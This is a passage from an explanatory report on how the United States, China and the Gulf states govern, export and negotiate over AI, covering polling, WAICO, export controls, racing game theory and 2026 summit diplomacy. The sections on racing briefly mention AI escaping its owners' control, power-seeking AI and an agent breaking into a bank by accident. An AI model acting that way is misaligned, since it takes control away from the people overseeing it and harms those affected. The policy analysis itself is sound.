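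| Courts | Can stop companies and the government | Can rule against companies, but do not overturn Party policy | Settle business and labour disputes, but do not overrule rulers |
| Shareholders | Can sell, sue or vote, with little power where a founder controls the votes | Can sell or sue, but the state can override them | Are mostly state funds and people close to the rulers |
| Journalists | Can investigate companies and officials | Can expose some company misconduct, rarely national leaders | Have little independence |
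| Workers | Can resign and speak out, with some legal protection | Can resign or bring labour claims, but cannot form independent unions | Can resign, though migrants may lose the right to stay |

In the United States these checks have changed companies' behaviour several times. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI made departing employees choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company, and it dropped the practice. In 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it. According to people cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate safety bill.

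Checks can also work against one another. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The employees showed they had power over the company, but they used it to defeat the board, which was responsible for supervising the chief executive.

Barkett argues that outsiders are less able to contest company leaders' visions of AI than their visions of earlier digital technologies. Journalists, critics and regulators used to interpret new technologies for themselves, but few people outside the labs understand how today's models behave. Independent audits, as in Illinois, could partly correct this. But the midterms suggest that Barkett underestimates ordinary politics, since voters can object to a data centre without understanding AI models.

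Elected politicians can also shut the public out. In 2023 Schumer led much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg objected at the time, and they want the next leader to hold open hearings. Companies and investors also try to influence who gets elected. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

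China's government responds to some criticism, mostly from experts and companies. The first draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was truthful. After public comments, regulators required only "effective measures" to improve the data's quality, and exempted research. People who object to the strategy itself have no such channel. Protests in November 2022 helped end China's zero-Covid policy, but the policy had by then lasted almost three years, and police detained some protesters.

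Many of the people whose jobs Altman's products may affect are neither his customers nor his shareholders, and nobody elected him. They can still campaign for a law against his plans, and he can't imprison them for it. The Chinese government can correct a company faster than Congress can, as its rules on humanlike AI show, but nobody outside the Party can reliably correct the government. China's system is therefore better at fixing mistakes its leaders recognise. The American system is better at exposing mistakes that powerful people would prefer to ignore, but this has so far led to few binding federal rules, so its advantage depends partly on what Congress does next.

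### Why are people in China so optimistic?

People in China report far more trust in AI than Americans do. In a poll of about 1,000 people in each country by the communications firm Edelman, 87% in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States (*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025)).

The polling company Ipsos asks whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2022, 78% of respondents in China agreed, compared with 76% in Saudi Arabia and 35% in the United States. By 2025, agreement had risen by nine percentage points in China, which implies about 87%, and by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent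 than the general population.

Recent figures for the Gulf are less precise. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. In emerging economies, a group that included China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Online surveys in the Gulf probably also miss many migrant construction and domestic workers.

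Americans lean toward more regulation of AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 41% of Americans expect federal regulation not to go far enough, while 27% expect it to go too far. It also cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

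One explanation for Chinese optimism is that most adults in China have seen incomes rise enormously while new technology spread, so they have reason to expect the same from AI. Many Americans, by contrast, associate recent technology with social media and lost factory jobs. Another explanation is trust in government, which is much higher in China than in the United States, according to Edelman's surveys. People who expect the state to control a technology's dangers can more easily welcome it.

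People in China may also give guarded answers. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* with list experiments. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and another the same list plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Party. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. Support for the Party was over 90% when people were asked directly but between 50% and 70% in the experiments.

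Fear could therefore inflate reported trust in government, but it probably explains less of the enthusiasm for AI, which is a safer subject. Even if 20 to 40 percentage points of China's 87% were insincere, the remaining 47% to 67% would still be well above the American 32%.

Brazilians can criticise their government freely, trust it much less than people in China say they trust theirs, and have seen little economic growth in the past decade. Yet 67% of them trust AI, compared with 87% of people in China and 32% of Americans. Much of the gap between China and the United States may therefore have little to do with China's political system or its growth. People in middle-income countries may have more to gain from a cheap AI tutor or medical adviser because they have less access to good human ones.

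## What does each side offer the rest of the world?

Most countries build no frontier models, so they will have to get advanced AI from abroad. China offers them models they can download and membership of a new international organisation. The United States offers complete systems built by American companies. The Gulf monarchies use technology from both and want to sell computing power to their neighbours.

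### What 29 countries signed in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ten of the founding countries are African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

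Reports of Chinese AI partnerships with 28 countries probably refer to this agreement, in which case the countries signed one shared text rather than 28 separate deals. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, adds that a Council will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. Neither account mentions a budget, a duty to buy Chinese technology or rules that members must adopt, so the signatories seem to have committed to little by joining.

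WAICO's three priorities are training and joint research, matching countries that want AI with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations. The matching service is probably the most valuable to China, because most of the large AI suppliers among the members are Chinese. The service is meant to advance "AI+" projects, the approach the State Council has adopted at home.

The RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO will also work on harmonising technical standards. Standards can outlast contracts. If Zambia's hospitals store their records in a format that Chinese suppliers use, an American company that wants to replace those suppliers will have to adapt to that format. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese standards.

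SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share is closer to 40%, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. India, Japan and every EU country have stayed out. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy to join.

### Free models and 5,000 training places

*As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Xi opened the conference in person for the first time and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University develops the idea in *Beyond the AI race* (2026), published by the university's CISS. Xiao argues that some countries treat AI as a strategic asset to guard with export controls and alliances, while China wants to share its benefits through open innovation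 and training.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. A model's published weights fit this definition well, but the computing power to run them does not, since a chip processing one hospital's scans cannot process another's at the same time.

The computing power needed to run a large open-weight model can be expensive. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released at the conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common form of compression, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost roughly $540,000, excluding servers, electricity and engineers. A ministry could afford this, but most schools could not. Smaller open models run on a laptop and are good enough for many tasks.

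China can't easily supply the chips that other countries lack. Huawei sells data-centre equipment abroad, but the chips it produces add up to far less computing power than Nvidia's, and Chinese labs want all of them.

China has also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, which would be fewer than 40 each if spread across about 130 countries. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes a college in Suzhou where trainees from Indonesia and Laos learn about industrial automation and "the Chinese perspective on AI", and a US-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso that teaches digital skills based on American technology. People tend to keep using the tools they learned on, so even small courses can win customers.

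### The American menu

Trump ordered a programme to export complete American AI systems in July 2025. It aims to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the five layers that groups of companies had to include in their packages: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

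Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion in March. By July companies had submitted 78 applications (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026)), and on 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. American diplomats will now present the groups' packages to foreign governments as a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The groups can also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have been able to apply for help with single deals that don't include all five layers.

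A health ministry with few engineers may find a complete system attractive because one group of suppliers has to make all the parts work together. But the ministry may later struggle to replace a single part, such as the model, when a cheaper one appears.

*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the US government should use the programme as economic statecraft. Winter-Levy and Tawil worry that it will merely approve deals companies would pursue anyway. The choice of Salesforce, a business software company, gives this concern some support, since its technology was already used for government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would achieve more if federal loans brought American AI to countries companies now consider too poor or too risky.

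American companies also have their own schemes. OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, helps governments build domestic data centres and adapts ChatGPT to local languages and needs. OpenAI also asks its partners to invest in the wider Stargate project, so some of their money may fund infrastructure abroad.

The US State Department leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. In August its members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Greece, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the UAE, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That month the department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods between members (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). The department plans to spend $50 million on a system for certifying where these goods come from, starting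 with Panama's ports and customs.

### The Gulf as buyer and seller

Gulf governments get their chips mainly from the United States, but they and their companies also use Chinese models. Abu Dhabi's K2 Think is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Saudi oil company Aramco said in 2025 that it was running DeepSeek in its own data centre.

On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), uses "SI" to mean all AI, as the White House now does. Up to 100,000 chips would go to QAI, the national AI company. By comparison, Huawei's large site in Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The other 200,000 chips are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Qatar must meet requirements on physical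 security, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance.

Political loyalty seems to help governments get chips from the United States. Washington relaxed its curbs on chips for the UAE after the country supported it in the Iran conflict, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. But a government that gains chips this way could lose them after a quarrel with Washington.

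The Gulf states want to resell much of this capacity. OpenAI has said the planned Abu Dhabi campus could serve people within 2,000 miles, an area that includes India and much of East Africa. In November 2025 the UAE promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Its technology institute also gives away the Falcon models. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya, including a data centre powered by geothermal energy. Kenya has since also become a founding member of WAICO.

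An African start-up that rents computing power from Abu Dhabi avoids the cost of a data centre and the power station to run it. But it relies on an Emirati company that relies on American export licences.

### What would a country come to depend on?

| | Chinese offer | American offer | Gulf offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buyers mostly have to find their own, since Huawei has few to spare | The best available, if Washington allows the export | American chips in Gulf data centres, under American conditions |
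| Cloud services | Optional for open-weight models | Necessary for the leading closed models | The main product |
| Updates | Users keep the old version, but labs can stop releasing new ones | Arrive automatically, but the company or Washington can cut off access | Depend on whose model the customer runs |
| Data | Stays at home if the country runs the model itself, goes to the company if people use its app | Usually passes through an American company's systems | Usually passes through Gulf data centres |
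| Standards | WAICO plans to harmonise them | Each group of suppliers brings its own | Mostly follow the American suppliers |

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer models they can keep, such as a copy of Qwen on a hospital's own machines.

One drawback of China's open-weight models is that their developers train them to avoid some political subjects, and a model still avoids them after a school downloads it. Skilled users can retrain a model to discuss these subjects, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but few schools have anyone with those skills.

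Storing data at home doesn't fully prevent foreign access. A 2018 American law lets courts order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and a 2017 Chinese law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. A country is best protected when its own people run the machines.

### How Malaysia deals with both sides

Malaysia is a founding member of WAICO and one of Asia's main locations for foreign data centres. In 2024 Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion in the country over four years, and Malaysia's trade minister said ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would spend about $2.1 billion on an AI hub there.

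Washington made this balance harder to keep in November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica, so membership does not guarantee access to chips.

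The rule also covers data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Exporters need a licence to send these data centres advanced chips, and operators that already have such customers have 90 days to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as closing a gap, since Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not import. Commercial recommendation systems are exempt. A Malaysian data centre could therefore probably keep running TikTok's recommendation system, but it would need a licence to train ByteDance's next chatbot.

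Chinese chips would be an alternative, but Malaysia has been wary of them. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026, but her ministry quickly withdrew the statement. That order would have been only 3% of what QAI may now buy from American companies.

Malaysian companies can still combine the two offers by running a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, because the new rule restricts who gets the computing power, not whose model they run on it. Malaysia would get a cheap model it can keep and better hardware than China can sell it, and would depend on Washington mainly for more chips. But if American officials decide that Malaysia tolerates evasion of the rule, they may impose import restrictions, which would hurt industries unrelated to AI.

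### Are Chinese models winning?

Chinese open-weight models are clearly popular, but how popular depends on the measure. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Developers from other countries or without a clear nationality accounted for the rest.

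Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while one downloaded copy may serve a million people. Closed models such as ChatGPT can't be downloaded, so download rankings leave out most of America's best AI.

OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, measures use more directly. In a study with Andreessen Horowitz, it found that Chinese open models handled an average of about 13% of its traffic over a year ending in late 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Closed models, most of them American, handled the majority. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and switch between them, so they probably use Chinese models more than large companies do.

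Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's 2025 market share outside China was highest in places such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. It also estimated that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern is plausible, since some people use Chinese AI because it is cheap and open and others because they have few alternatives.

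All three measurements are about a year old and predate Kimi K3, so the Chinese share may well be higher now. American companies still receive most of the money, but revenue doesn't fully measure influence, because a free model earns nothing even when a whole country's developers build on it. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, switched from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 for a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages. Users of that version rely partly on Alibaba's work, though they may never pay the company anything.

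### Sharing, with a licence

Three months after Xi's speech, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

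Countries that have already downloaded Chinese models would lose nothing, but their access to future models is uncertain because unreleased models are not public. The draft promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, but officials could still refuse or delay a licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

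The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign hospital might therefore be able to use a restricted Chinese model only as a service run from China. The hospital would then depend on its supplier much as Anthropic's customers do, and would lose the main advantage of the Chinese offer.

Beijing could impose controls and still be sincere about sharing, since a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is a bad candidate for a public good. But the controls would also give Beijing a legal way to keep its best models at home for commercial or strategic reasons. Foreign governments will learn more from how Chinese labs release their next few leading models than from the draft. If the labs still publish the weights promptly, the licences are probably a formality. If they offer their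 best models only as services while older ones stay free, China will be sharing roughly what it can give away without losing a commercial or strategic advantage.

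## Do different visions obstruct international agreement?

China and the United States compete to supply other countries with AI, but a plague or computer virus that someone designed with either country's models would spread across borders. Both countries would be safer if their governments agreed on some limits on AI, and observers disagree about whether the two governments' different visions of AI obstruct such an agreement.

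One view is that the different visions block agreement, since a government that wants AI in every clinic has little reason to accept the same rules as companies that want superintelligence. Another view is that the obstacle is rivalry, because two great powers that distrust each other would struggle to agree even if they wanted the same thing from AI. The most hopeful view is that the difference helps. Graylin writes that "a race is not a race if the competitors are headed to different destinations," and on this view only one side wants superintelligence.

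### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game can test the hopeful view. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Suppose a country values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is then always better, because it brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. If both countries think this way, both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

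If we swap the 4 and the 3, a country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, perhaps because its leaders fear losing control of what they build. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then on average holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing if *p* is at least one half. This game is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone.

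If America has the first ranking and China the second, America races whatever China does. Chinese leaders can see this, so for them *p* is zero. They therefore race too, despite their preference for restraint, because 2 is better than 1.

Two countries that both prefer mutual restraint can also end up racing. If Chinese officials thought there was only a 40% chance that America would hold back, the expected value of racing would be 2.4 for them, against 2.2 for restraint. This supports the view that distrust can block agreement even when countries share the same goals.

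The hopeful view is more plausible if China's leaders think that superintelligence is impossible, or that nobody could keep a lead in it. They would then rather spend the money on factories and clinics, even if America raced. That would avoid a race between the two countries without producing an agreement, because America would have no reason to make concessions in return for restraint that China was already showing. China would join the race if an American breakthrough changed its leaders' minds.

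Different aims could also make a bargain easier. America might sell China chips for hospitals in return for limits on the largest training runs. But chips used to read scans can also help train a frontier model, so America would need a way to check how China used them.

Graylin sees AI development as a stag hunt in which the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares, or practical applications. This assumes that the United States needs China's help to build superintelligence, but American labs expect to succeed without it. Graylin wants both countries to focus on applications first and pursue superintelligence together later. He accepts that military competition is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, but says the countries play it repeatedly, so each can reward cooperation and punish cheating. That works only if both governments expect another round,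 and a government that thinks the winner will dominate forever won't expect one.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would bring three dangers, two of them familiar from older arms races. The simplest is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win.

The second is war. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals could both believe they would win. A government might also strike early if it feared that AI would soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such detection methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence. But fear alone could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

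Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why a preventive war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. They think the risk would be much higher if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

The third danger, which is new, is that the winner might lose control of its own AI, because racing leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and tempts developers to loosen restraints. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this doesn't mean they expected it to succeed. A government that took this danger seriously would no longer see winning alone as the best outcome, so it would move from the first ranking in the game to the second.

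Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring to enforce a ban, so they put more hope in sharing safety research. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas permissive action links don't make nuclear weapons more powerful.

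### The case for racing

Two of the same researchers set out the opposing argument in more detail a year earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
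- Some other country is racing already, or probably will.

Supporters of racing also argue that if AGI will cure diseases, people benefit from having it sooner. They say safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may need them as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow their work as well. They also argue that if AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become a huge one.

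If all this is true, holding back looks reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond by changing the payoffs in three steps.

| Outcome for a country | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting dominance | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

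Different visions first lower the value of a mutual race. Solving alignment would deal with the danger of AI seizing power, but AI could still lead to catastrophe if someone misused an obedient system, a frightened rival started a war, or people gradually handed over so much to machines that nobody was in charge. Dealing with these dangers takes laws and treaties, and better AI doesn't help legislators write them much faster.

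Racing would also undermine the safety research its supporters rely on. A test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from delaying the release. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. AI assistants might make up some of the lost time, but in a race their owners would be tempted to use them to build more powerful models instead.

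In the second step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the reward for winning is lower than it seems. A country may need a very large lead to dominate, and rivals can steal a model, copy its abilities through distillation or sabotage the data centre. The current gap of a few months between American and Chinese models fits this argument. A self-improving AI could widen the gap, but its owners would also be most likely to lose control of it at that point.

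These two steps are not enough to justify restraint. Under the payoffs in the third column, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a careful government would still race. The case against racing therefore depends on the last step, which relies on cooperation being possible. In that step, the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks of AI and of war. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one-in-three threshold is just an illustration.

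They do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, the situation that supporters of racing fear most. They call this certainty unrealistic, since a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they saw no race yet, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved between countries and many labs published their models' weights. That evidence is weaker now, because since October 2026 China has proposed export controls on AI technologies and the United States has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad.

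Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries should threaten to sabotage any project that came close to building superintelligence. Such threats might give researchers more time to work on safety. But if data centres became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only way to carry out the threat, and a government could fire them because it had misjudged what a rival was training.

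### The record of 2026

Diplomats tested these arguments several times in 2026. In the table, "purpose" means governments wanted different things, "power" means they feared giving a rival an advantage or authority over them, and "verification" means they could not check whether others kept their word.

| Initiative | Result | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue, September | Talks about risks and benefits | Power |
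| US–China incident channel, September | Agreement to set it up, without a definition of "incident" | Power |
| Human control of military AI, November | An understanding that an American official described | Verification |
| US–China–Russia nuclear declaration, November | Dialogue about nuclear risks, without a timetable | Power |
| UN scientific panel | Scientific advice | Power |
| António Guterres's call for a global framework, November | A one-year deadline that governments have not accepted | Power, and some difference of purpose |
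| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Power for the two largest countries |

Power comes up most often, but governments rarely give their real reasons for refusing something, so these are judgements.

### Why Beijing and Washington began to talk

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, soon after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for keeping technology from China. Then they began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving its phone networks and infrastructure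 exposed.

Countries can worry about cyberattacks whatever they believe about superintelligence. China's emphasis on diffusion may give it more reason to want an agreement on cyberattacks, because a country with AI in every factory has more to protect from hackers.

Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators explained the talks differently before the September summit. They said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected more American restrictions. Researchers at Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted that the people handling the AI talks were mainly the two countries' trade negotiators. These officials meet often, which makes it easier to get things done. But their involvement also ties the talks to quarrels over chips, so a dispute about exports could interrupt safety discussions.

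### The September agreements

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump wrote on 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

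The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, though they used different names for the technology. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of outcomes, with AI in seventh place. According to the same document, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

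Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank by accident, Washington would want to explain quickly, before Beijing mistook it for an attack. But if a lab found in testing that its model could break into banks, a warning would also reveal to Beijing what American AI could do. Each government wants to hear about the other's accidents and has reason to hide its own, and this would be true even if they shared a vision of AI.

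Vague wording had already helped China and the United States earlier in the year. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the May summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity is tolerable in a statement about friendship but riskier in a warning system, where two officials may discover only during a crisis that they define "incident" differently.

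Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set limits on the dialogue almost immediately, writing that the United States was committed to talking but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

Kratsios's statement is the best evidence that different visions obstruct agreement. China wants the United Nations to play a leading role, while the Trump administration wants no international body to control AI. But this disagreement is about who should make the rules and has little to do with superintelligence. Trump is just as hostile to international bodies that have nothing to do with AI. In Shenzhen he spoke of "rogue globalist organizations such as the International Criminal Court", according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on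 nuclear risks* (2026).

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned of harm to innovation.

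Yet the two men also reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not defined it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Since his administration uses "superintelligence" for all AI, it is hard to know what they talked about.

Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first promise is stricter. Some warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, which the first promise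 would forbid but the second probably would not.

Neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding on human control of military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

Both leaders say they want human control, so the obstacle here is verifying it, not a difference in purpose. An officer who has three seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is "involved", but may have no real choice. An inspector could not tell from looking at the missile how much choice officers had.

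Power also shaped the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November, three days before it, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, but also that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug at the airport and quotes Trump promising that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Relying on the two leaders also weakens the understanding, because their unwritten promise may not outlast them.

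That day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons had expired in February. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so China has little reason to accept limits now. The three leaders stated the same purpose but could not agree on numbers, which strongly supports the view that rivalry can block agreement by itself.

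### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN has an independent scientific panel on AI, modelled loosely on the one for climate change. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with China voting in favour and the United States against. The United States objected to giving the UN influence over AI. Neither verification nor the burden of following the panel's findings explains its vote, because the panel can assess evidence but cannot regulate anyone.

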